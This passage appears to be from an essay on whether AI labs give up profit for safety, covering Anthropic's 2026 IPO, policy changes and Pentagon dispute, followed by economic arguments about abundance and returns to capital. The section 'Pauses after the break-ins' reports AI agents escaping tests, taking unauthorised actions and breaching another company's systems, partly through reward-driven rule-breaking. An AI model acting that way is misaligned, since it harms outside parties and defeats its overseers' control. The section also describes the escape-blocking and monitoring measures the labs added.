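Investors bought the shares anyway. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). Trading began on November 19, and the shares rose 17% (The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026)). The offering raised $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to selling shareholders (Anthropic (2026)). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA,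 bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares. Even without the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, the offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

Investors don't seem to be put off by having almost no voting power when growth is fast enough. The sale is weak evidence of whether they would pay for caution, since the company promised so little of it in the filing.

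### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, the pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered both training and releasing stronger models, regardless of what rivals did. The company kept to the policy when the cost was modest. In May 2025, for example, it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and extra filters because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

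In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a weaker promise to delay if Anthropic both leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

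Kaplan's reason is somewhat persuasive, since in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Such a promise is useful because the company makes it before knowing how much a pause will cost, and it stops being useful if the company can withdraw it once the cost becomes clear. Andrew Strait warned in 2024 that such commitments could give way to the profit motive, and he looks right in this case, even if Kaplan was sincere.

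The promise therefore fails the second part of the test. Keeping it could have been very costly, no law or contract required Anthropic to do so, and Anthropic dropped it. A firm that cared only about profit would have done the same, if it had ever made such a promise.

Other labs had left themselves a way out from the start or added one earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said since April 2025 that the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework says that its adoption may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar protocols. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to stop developing a model with critical risks that it can't reduce, but Meta itself decides when a model has reached that point.

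Anthropic's new policy relies more on regular risk reports. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded in November that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic published the report and let an outsider criticise it, which is more than most companies do. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

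### A model kept from general sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to take over the institute's small test network. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to large technology companies and several dozen organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

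Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone. Nobody outside the company can estimate this amount, partly because chips were scarce and Anthropic may not have been able to serve such a large model to everyone anyway. The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity for the model's abilities and closer ties with big customers, some of which are its investors and suppliers. The partners got a head start over smaller firms, and users of the partners' software gained some protection without paying.

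A profit-seeking firm might well have done something similar, because a model that let criminals break into banks would have hurt Anthropic's customers and invited lawsuits. But such a firm would probably have looked harder for a way to sell the model sooner, with filters.

Anthropic eventually found a way to keep restricting dangerous abilities and still recover most of the lost sales. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

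### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is the clearest case of a lab accepting a loss. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). When Anthropic would not drop its demand in February 2026, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of military contracts.

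The $200 million contract was small. It equals about a day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, though it was a larger share of sales in February. The label was a much bigger threat, because military contractors might have stopped using Claude altogether. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that this could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

Anthropic has stuck to its position in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could discourage other labs from attaching conditions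 to government sales.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said that the agreement also ruled out both uses. If that is right, Anthropic lost a lot over a difference in wording. If the protections are weaker than those Anthropic sought, the military got most of what it wanted from a competitor, which is the outcome expected under the race argument when only one lab holds back.

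Some customers rewarded Anthropic, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic is unlikely to have expected this to make up for billions in lost business, so a firm that cared only about profit would probably have signed. But the refusal was narrow. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven targeting system was running Claude when American forces used the system in the war on Iran. The refusal also concerned what a customer may do with a model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would slow down its own research.

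### Pauses after the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and acted against real computer systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that several OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

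Both companies traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat or break rules because that earns more. Anthropic found that its model had kept treating its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

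If each of those engineers costs $1 million a year, the transfer comes to $150 million, or less than a day of Anthropic's sales. The pauses cost more, but each covered only part of a lab's training, and both companies kept selling their existing models.

A profit-seeking firm would probably have paused too. A lab whose agents break into another company's systems can expect lawsuits, nervous customers and attention from regulators, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The repairs also protected the labs' products. The market view predicts roughly this kind of safety spending, and legal risk added to the motive.

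Two close rivals slowed down within weeks of each other, soon after many of their employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that labs can hold back if each expects the other to do so. But the companies had made each other no promises, and neither could verify what the other was doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

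### Six weeks in November

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research stronger ones.

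This went further than the company had suggested a month earlier, when it told investors in its prospectus that pacing had to be industry-wide. Nobody forced it to act, and it had no accident to cite as a reason. It seems that a firm interested only in profit would have started the training run.

The cost was probably modest, however. Anthropic's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would raise that by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $800 million, less than 1% of the $117.6 billion that the company had just received from its share sales. The delay would cost far more if it let a rival take the lead for good, but Amodei would probably not have chosen it in that case.

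The safety benefit looks small too. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the 42-day training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That isn't surprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other labs haven't stopped. In Gan's scenario, three more days before the end of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points.

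That calculation leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it kept someone from stealing the model. Anthropic's delay may also make it easier for a rival to announce a delay. If no rival has done so by the time training starts in January, the case for a common rule gets stronger, because Anthropic will have gained only two or three days despite having about as much money and as little shareholder pressure as one could hope for.

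It is too early to say whether Anthropic will keep all these commitments. The one on releases, which has no end date, will probably be harder to keep. The answer to Sharma's question about missed revenue targets will become clear if a competitor releases a clearly better model while Anthropic's filters still aren't good enough.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other large labs seems to have announced a comparable pause in training. According to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. It had limited an earlier one, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users, but this could equally have been a precaution or the result of a chip shortage.

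Google's older decisions are more informative because we know how they ended. In 2021 it had a capable chatbot called LaMDA, which it kept from the public partly out of concern for its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google dropped its caution and announced a chatbot of its own. Waiting had hurt Google by giving OpenAI the market's attention. The case is a good example of how competition weakens restraint, but a poor example of a company sacrificing profit for safety, because a profit-seeking firm might also have waited to protect its search business.

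Google also refused military work, years before Anthropic did. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, then a programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took over the work. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise, citing global competition for leadership in AI. It had kept the promise for almost seven years, though for much of that time there was little money in selling AI to the military, and Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old.

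Meta used to publish its models for anyone to download but became more guarded as they improved. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta did not offer its next major model, Muse Spark, for download. Withholding a model avoids one danger, since nobody can withdraw it once people have copied it. It also lets Meta charge for access, so a purely commercial firm would have done the same. Meta's clearest retreat came under press scrutiny. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and the company removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

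xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, does worst on the test. In January 2026 users of its chatbot Grok were producing sexualised images of real women and children. The company first limited image generation on X, its social network, to paying subscribers, which put the harmful feature behind a price. Only after several governments had opened investigations or blocked Grok did it stop users from editing pictures of real people in this way. The victims were outsiders to the sale. Customers didn't make xAI fix the problem, and regulators apparently did.

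The comparison isn't perfectly fair. Anthropic publishes more about its own decisions than the others do, partly because a reputation for caution helps it recruit, and the comparison leaves out any dangerous project that a lab cancelled without announcing it. Google and Meta also earn most of their money from other businesses, so they could afford to go slower than a company that depends on its models for nearly all its revenue, but they don't appear to have done so.

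### The critics and the companies' replies

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main criticism is that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also point to the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists a varied group of signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI to develop faster. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed.

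The main charge is hard to dispute as a description, because Anthropic presents AI-assisted AI research as the core of its plan in its own prospectus. The company's defence is that somebody will build such systems, and that a careful lab at the front can set standards and influence governments. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". The company's conduct over the year partly supports both sides. It accepted a loss over the Pentagon's terms and a small one in November, but it never gave up its place at the frontier, which its defence depends on keeping. The test can't settle the disagreement, because a lab could pass it on every decision in this section and still be building what its critics fear.

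Some of the criticism came from the companies' own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). The August pause partly supports that reply, although it came after the break-in.

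Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than signing a petition, because the person who resigns gives up a job. It doesn't show that the person is right, and we can't infer what most employees think from two departures at companies with thousands of staff.

Departures could still change what labs do. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and people who leave a company over safety send it the same kind of message. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit the frontier labs altogether. If many of them did, the labs would have trouble replacing them and might offer concessions to keep the rest. But the labs would also lose the people most likely to object to the next release, and many who signed the petition for a common rule.

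## The case that abundance would end the scarcity behind capital

Even Anthropic, with plenty of cash and little pressure from shareholders, delayed its training by only six weeks. A lab that wanted to wait for years would need backers who could do without a return. Some people expect AI to make capital so plentiful that owning it will pay almost nothing anyway.

The argument goes like this:

1. AI makes information and design nearly free.
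2. AI and robots then make energy and labour cheap.
3. Most goods come down to design, energy, labour and machines, so most goods become cheap.
4. Capital earns a return only while it is scarce, and cheap machines end its scarcity.
5. The return on capital therefore fades, along with the economic system that depends on it.

No single writer makes the whole case. Most of the claims that goods will become cheap come from people who run AI and robotics companies, while the claim that capital will stop being scarce comes from Keynes, who died in 1946. Some of the people who predict cheap goods expect capital to become more important.

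### Cheap intelligence, energy and labour

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He writes that these two have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with an abundance of both, plus good governance, people could "theoretically have anything else".

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall almost to the cost of the electricity it uses, once machines build the data centres. He said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which would cost about three thousandths of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI charges about an eighth of a cent for a 1,000-token answer from GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures describe different models a year apart, but they suggest that electricity accounts for only a few per cent of the price. The rest has to cover chips, buildings, staff and research, so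 automation would have to make those cheap too.

The essay contains less about why energy itself will be cheap. In *Capital*, a chapter of *The World After Capital*, the venture capitalist Wenger cites an estimate that solar panels on less than 0.1% of the Earth's surface could meet all of today's energy needs. Wenger concludes that people lack the will, not the means, to build enough panels. A world full of robots would need more energy, but there is plenty of surface left for more panels.

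For labour, Altman imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, to build more. Their number would reach a billion in ten years if it doubled every year, or in thirty if it doubled every three. The doubling time depends on how quickly robots could reproduce the mines and chip plants they rely on as well as themselves, and nobody has built a supply chain that can copy itself.

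Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expects a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). He says they would look after children and elderly parents, produce more than people could consume, and build a castle for anyone who wanted one. He predicts a "universal high income" and isn't sure that money will still matter. A few days later, he called an age of abundance the most likely outcome but said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since people who still have jobs would presumably want to be paid.

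Fore points out that Musk has made such predictions for years and kept postponing the date. Musk's $1 trillion Tesla pay package includes a target of delivering a million robots, and Tesla has had trouble developing them.

### Whether goods reduce to labour and energy

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) argues that labour is the main cost at many stages of the supply chain. If robots build a house on land you already own, using solar power and materials from the site, the house costs little more than the rent on the robots. If other robots built those robots, the rent is lower still. Altman asks readers to imagine the price of everything halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost $12,500 after ten years and about $390 after twenty.

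The example leaves out the cost of the land. The price of a brick covers wages, fuel, the use of a kiln and some clay. Producing the fuel and the kiln also took labour, other machines and natural resources. At every stage, cheap robots remove the wages but not what the owners of land and minerals charge.

Suppose that wages at all stages of production make up 70% of the cost of the $400,000 house, the return on capital 15%, and payments for land and minerals 15%. If robots do the work for a tenth of the wages and capital earns nothing, the price falls to $88,000. Of that, $60,000 goes to the owners of land and minerals, so further progress in robotics can remove only the other $28,000.

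### Why capital earns a return

Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), argues that an asset earns more over its life than it cost to make only because it is scarce. A machine that costs 100 and lasts 20 years loses 5 in value each year. While such machines are scarce, users might pay 15 a year to rent one. The owner sets aside 5 for a replacement and keeps 10, a return of 10%.

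Other investors notice and build more machines. The new ones go to less valuable uses, so the hire charge falls to 7 and the return to 2%. When the charge reaches 5, owners earn nothing beyond upkeep. Each machine still does as much physical work as before, but its owner can no longer charge for its scarcity.

Keynes called this outcome "the euthanasia of the rentier", a rentier being someone who lives on income from owning things. He thought there might be intrinsic reasons for land to be scarce, but none for capital, since people can always build more of it. He guessed that a modern community with sensible policy and a slowly growing population could bring the return on capital down to about zero within a generation.

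People could still save, but their savings wouldn't grow. Keynes compared such savers to the father of the poet Alexander Pope, who retired with a chest of guineas and took out what his household needed. Savings of $1 million would pay for $50,000 of spending a year forever at a 5% return, but for only 20 years at zero.

Musk goes further and says that saving money will be pointless, according to *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026). A zero return wouldn't by itself make saving pointless. Pope's father earned no interest on his guineas, but he still needed them in retirement. Saving becomes pointless only if goods are so cheap that retired people can live well on almost nothing, or if somebody else guarantees them an income.

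### Cheaper machines can raise the return

The return on a new machine also depends on what it costs to make, as Keynes recognised. Suppose robots cut that cost from 100 to 20 while users still pay 15 a year to hire the machine. The owner now sets aside only 1 a year to replace it and keeps 14, a return of 70%. Many more machines must be built before the hire charge falls from 15 to 1, and until then automation makes owners richer.

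Inventors can also create new kinds of scarce capital before the old kinds become plentiful. Keynes called it "full investment" when no additional durable good of any type would earn more than its replacement cost. He thought that with enough investment this might happen within 25 years, though he noted that it never had. Ninety years later, investors are still paying for data centres, which he couldn't have had in mind. If AI speeds up invention, it may create profitable new uses for capital as fast as robots fill the existing ones.

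More seriously, the claim about robots weakens the claim about capital. In Keynes's account, the return on capital falls partly because a growing stock of machines has to share a limited number of workers. If robots can do the workers' jobs, the extra machines never run short of labour, which is why some economic models of full automation keep the return high. The return would then fall only if people had as much as they wanted, or if some other input ran short, in which case the owners of that input would collect the income.

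### Whether people would have enough

Keynes thought people could have enough. His essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Even an eightfold rise needs growth of only 2.1% a year. He concluded that, without major wars or a large rise in population, the world might solve its economic problem by about 2030.

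Keynes divided needs into those that people feel whatever their neighbours have and those that they can satisfy only by having more than their neighbours. He thought the second kind, which economists associate with positional goods, might be insatiable. But he expected people to satisfy the first kind sooner than they realised and then turn to other purposes, perhaps working fifteen hours a week.

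Living standards in Britain and the United States have risen by roughly the amount Keynes predicted, but people still work long hours. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the economist Kaushik Basu considers the forecast about work very inaccurate. So people who became several times richer mostly went on wanting more. They might behave differently if they became a hundred times richer, but Keynes's essay now gives little reason to expect that.

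Keynes thought people would need the profit motive for at least another century. "Avarice and usury and precaution must be our gods for a little longer", he wrote, because only they could lead people out of economic necessity. On this view, capitalism ends because it has succeeded, and a country that abandoned it too soon would stay poor.

### Building when nobody profits

Machines wear out, so even an economy with a zero return on capital has to keep building them. If a typical $38 billion AI data centre lasts ten years, it has to bring in about $7.1 billion a year to cover its running costs and give investors a 10% annual return. If investors earn nothing, it still has to bring in $4.7 billion a year, of which $3.8 billion goes towards a replacement. Customers would pay a third less, but the computing would still be far from free.

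Capital formation can therefore continue after the owners' income has gone, but somebody has to provide the first $38 billion. People saving for old age might provide it just to get their money back later, as long as no safer place to keep it paid more. Keynes also expected the state to save on everyone's behalf if private saving ran out before capital became plentiful.

Wenger suggests that robots could remove even this need for finance. Builders need finance because their workers and suppliers want payment before the factory earns anything. If everybody's needs were already met, people might not insist on payment in advance, and sufficiently advanced robots could do the work instead of people. But robots that spend a year building a data centre can't spend that year building hospitals, so people would still have to give something up, as they do when they save.

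Keynes didn't believe markets would reach a zero return by themselves. Money costs almost nothing to keep, so nobody will lend it at a negative interest rate, and lending also involves expense and uncertainty. He thought this might stop long-term interest rates from falling below 2 or 2.5%. Investors would then refuse to build machines that returned less. If people went on trying to save, businesses would lose money and lay off workers until the community was too poor to save, which Keynes compared to the fate of Midas.

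Rapidly falling prices could make this problem worse. Lichtenberg reports that Altman has said GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". If prices halved every two years, idle cash would double in buying power over the same period. Few people would buy a machine now if it would cost half as much in two years, unless it earned back much of its price in the meantime. A central bank could try to prevent this by creating enough money to keep the general price level steady, even as particular goods became cheap.

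To avoid the Midas outcome, Keynes wanted the government to hold interest rates down and take a large part in deciding how much the country invested. He called this a "somewhat comprehensive socialisation of investment", though he would have left most businesses in private hands. So his argument is closer to a policy proposal than a prediction about what cheap machines will do to capitalism.

Keynes also expected people to go on earning money from risky investments if they chose well. His mechanism removes only the reward for owning capital. Much of the return that investors in a frontier lab hope for is a reward for picking the winner, which could survive that change. Keynes did suspect that, with safe returns gone, investors might chase risky ones so eagerly that they lost money overall.

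### Paying for the first copy

Jeremy Rifkin also predicts the end of capitalism, but his argument is about prices rather than returns. Competition forces sellers to cut costs until an extra unit costs almost nothing to make, and prices fall with costs. Rifkin (2014), in *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism*, traces the pattern to 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster let millions of people swap music for free. He predicted that networks of sensors in homes, factories and power grids would push much of the economy towards zero marginal cost within two decades. People would increasingly share goods through nonprofits and cooperatives, and capitalism would survive as "a powerful niche player".

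Rifkin's definition of marginal cost in the book extract *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next* leaves out fixed costs, which he admits are "somewhat pricey" for solar and wind power. Fixed costs are nearly the whole cost of a solar farm. If the power sold at marginal cost, the owner could never recover them, and nobody would build the next farm. An AI lab whose rivals sell equally good answers has the same problem recovering its fixed costs.

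*Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy* (DeLong and Froomkin, 1999) explains the difficulty by distinguishing two functions of a price, which are to ration a good among buyers and to give producers a reason to make it. One price can serve both functions for bread. A file that anyone can copy for nothing doesn't need to be rationed, but someone still has to pay its creator.

Suppose a design costs $6 million to create and nothing to copy. A million people value it at $10 each and another million at $4. A seller who must set a single price will charge $10 and make $4 million after costs, and the second million people will go without it. If the design is free, everyone can use it and its total value is $14 million, but the creator loses $6 million and probably won't create another.

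The usual solution is a patent or copyright, which lets the creator exclude people who don't pay. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, observes that free-riding matters only for things that take effort to create, such as songs "rather than sunshine". Paul Romer used the same idea in a 1990 model of economic growth, in which firms pay for research because they can charge more than the marginal cost of using the resulting design. The drawback, in the example above, is that a million people go without.

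Governments can also pay for the design directly. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in research, because information is hard to sell without giving it away, and that public or nonprofit bodies should finance much of it. In the example, $6 million of public money buys $14 million of value. Governments can instead offer a prize and pay only for success. In 1839 the French government gave lifetime pensions to the inventors of the daguerreotype (an early form of photography) or their heirs, and made the process free to use in most of the world. The drawback is that officials have to judge what a design is worth.

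DeLong and Froomkin discuss several other options. Users can donate, as listeners do to American public radio. Advertisers can pay, as they did for broadcast television. A regulated monopoly can charge an approved price, though its regulators tend to end up favoring it. Yochai Benkler, another legal scholar, also lists social production, in which people make something together and share it, as the volunteers who write Wikipedia do.

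AI strengthens the case for free goods, because it lowers the cost of the original as well as the copies. If a model can produce the $6 million design for $60,000, the cost is 3 cents for each of the two million users, and a few enthusiasts could cover the full amount. But someone still has to pay the billions it costs to develop the model. Unlike a song, a model that runs only on its owner's computers is easy to withhold from people who don't pay, so the owner can charge for each new design even if the designs then circulate freely.

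### Knowing what to make

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. When the price of copper rises, thousands of businesses use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. An online forum post, *after scarcity economic frameworks for zero marginal cost*, accepts this but argues that prices work this way only when one person's use leaves less for others and sellers can exclude people who don't pay. Otherwise, it argues, the price reflects an artificial limit.

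That is right about copies, since the price of a song doesn't reflect how hard it is to make another copy. But what people would pay still helps show which songs are worth recording. DeLong and Froomkin compare a programme that fascinates 500,000 viewers with one that 30 million people slightly prefer to staring at the ceiling. Suppose the fans would pay $20 each and the others 10 cents. The first programme is worth $10 million and the second $3 million, but a channel funded by advertising will choose the second because it has sixty times as many viewers. Download counts would be misleading for the same reason.

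For physical goods, Hayek's point holds even if robots make everything cheap. A billion robots can't build everyone a castle while also staffing hospitals and caring for the elderly, so someone has to choose what they do. Prices are one way to make that choice, and none of the forecasts of abundance describes a replacement in any detail.

### Enough capital, too little attention

Wenger claims that capital has already stopped being scarce. His chapter *Scarcity* defines a thing as scarce when there is less of it than people need, whatever its price. He objects to definitions based on price because ownership alone can create a price. If a company owned the atmosphere and charged people to breathe, air would have a price even though there was plenty for everyone. He calls having enough to meet needs "sufficiency", and reserves "abundance" for a later stage. He thinks digital information is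 clearly on its way to abundance.

By this standard, Wenger concludes that there is enough physical capital to meet the need for food, clothing, shelter and most other things. He notes, for example, that 60 hours of labour in the United States paid for about 10 hours of light in 1800 and more than 100,000 hours by 1990. He warns, however, that climate change could make physical capital scarce again.

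None of this implies that the owners of capital will lose their income. Light became thousands of times cheaper, but electricity companies still charge for power and pay dividends. A machine keeps earning a return as long as people want more of what it makes at the current price, even if they could meet their needs with less. Keynes's rentier disappears only when people's wants beyond their needs are satisfied too, so Wenger can be right that there is enough capital to meet needs while its owners still earn income from it.

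Wenger argues that attention is now the scarce resource. In *Attention Is Scarce*, a part of the book, he contends that people have too little of it for needs such as finding meaning, and that markets can't allocate it. He accepts in *abundant artificial attention* that AI could soon supply unlimited attention, but argues that this would help only if the machines directed it at human flourishing, which requires solving the alignment problem first. He also thinks the race for superintelligence leaves too little human attention for that problem.

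### Owners without scarcity

Peter Frase's *Four Futures*, an essay from the time of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests, starts from an economy that no longer needs human labour. The outcome depends on whether resources are abundant and whether society is equal or hierarchical. Abundance with equality gives what Frase calls communism, something like *Star Trek*, where a replicator makes any object on demand and people work only because they enjoy it.

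Frase calls abundance with hierarchy "rentism". The replicator still exists, but you have to pay the company that owns the rights for a licence to use one, and pay another fee for the pattern of each thing you make. Goods that cost almost nothing to produce stay expensive because the law forbids people to make them without permission. Frase defines capitalism by wage labour, so he doesn't consider this capitalism, but the owners of the rights could be just as rich as capitalists.

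Frase's essay exposes the argument's weakest step, from cheap production to the end of owners' income. In Keynes's account, the return on capital disappears because anyone may build another machine. A patent or a secret prevents that, however cheap the machine is. The numbers that make up a frontier lab's trained model, called its weights, already work somewhat like the replicator's patterns.

Rentism has a problem because people without wages can't pay licence fees. Frase expects some of them to find work as designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but doubts that these jobs would be enough, especially once machines could do them too. Owners as a group would then gain from giving the public money to spend, but each would prefer the others to pay. A tax on all owners would solve this in the same way that a common rule would slow the racing labs.

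Altman proposed such a tax in a 2021 essay. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive part of the proceeds. At its listing price of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would contribute $37.5 billion a year, or about $140 for each American adult. The plan would raise little if abundance wiped out the value of capital, but Altman predicts in the same essay that power will shift further from labour to capital, and that companies and land will be the two main sources of wealth.

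## The case that scarcity would move and capital would matter more

In a 2021 essay, Altman predicts both cheap goods and more powerful owners, and both can happen at once. If machines can do workers' jobs, extra machines keep their value, and their owners may end up with nearly all income. People who own things that machines can't produce, such as land, could gain too.

### How easily machines replace workers

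Economists describe an economy's technology with a production function, a formula for output *Y* given capital *K* and labour *L*. If the number of workers is fixed and output is proportional to *K*^0.3, doubling the capital raises output by only 23% and cuts the return on one more machine by about 38%.

This is Keynes's case. The earlier machine cost 100, lost 5 in value each year and earned 15 while machines were scarce. With this formula, the hire charge falls to 5 and the owner's profit falls to zero once there are about 4.8 times as many machines.

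If machines can fully replace workers, output becomes *A* times *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *A* is what each unit of it produces in a year. The return on capital never falls, because twice as many machines produce twice as much. If *A* is 0.5, capital of 100 produces 50 a year. If people save 20% of that output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, the stock gains 10 and loses 5, so it grows by 5% a year. This rate stays the same however large the stock becomes, so growth has no limit.

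With the same saving and depreciation rates, the *K*^0.3 economy stops growing when capital equals four years' output, because all savings then go to replacing worn-out capital. Owners there earn 2.5% a year after depreciation, compared with 45% in the automated economy.

Most of the debate is about cases between these two. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between workers and machines when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. In the *K*^0.3 economy, the elasticity is 1, and capital's share of income stays at 30% however many machines there are. If capital's share instead starts at 40% and the number of machines per worker doubles, the share falls to 25% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to about 49% with an elasticity of 2.

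Wages can rise even while the workers' share of income shrinks. For example, if output is *Y* = (√(0.5*K*) + √*L*)², where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. With one unit of labour and two of capital, output is 4 and workers receive 2. With a hundred times as much capital, output is 121 and workers receive 11. Their pay is 5.5 times as high, but their share has dropped from 50% to 9%.

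### What Trammell and Patel predict

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Capital such as hammers loses value when there are too few workers to use it, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, supports this for the United States. They expect full automation to end this effect and push capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40% in rich countries, towards 100%.

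They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75.

They expect it to go higher, because much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which contribute little to an automated economy. Ownership of company shares is far more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient probably well above 0.9. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

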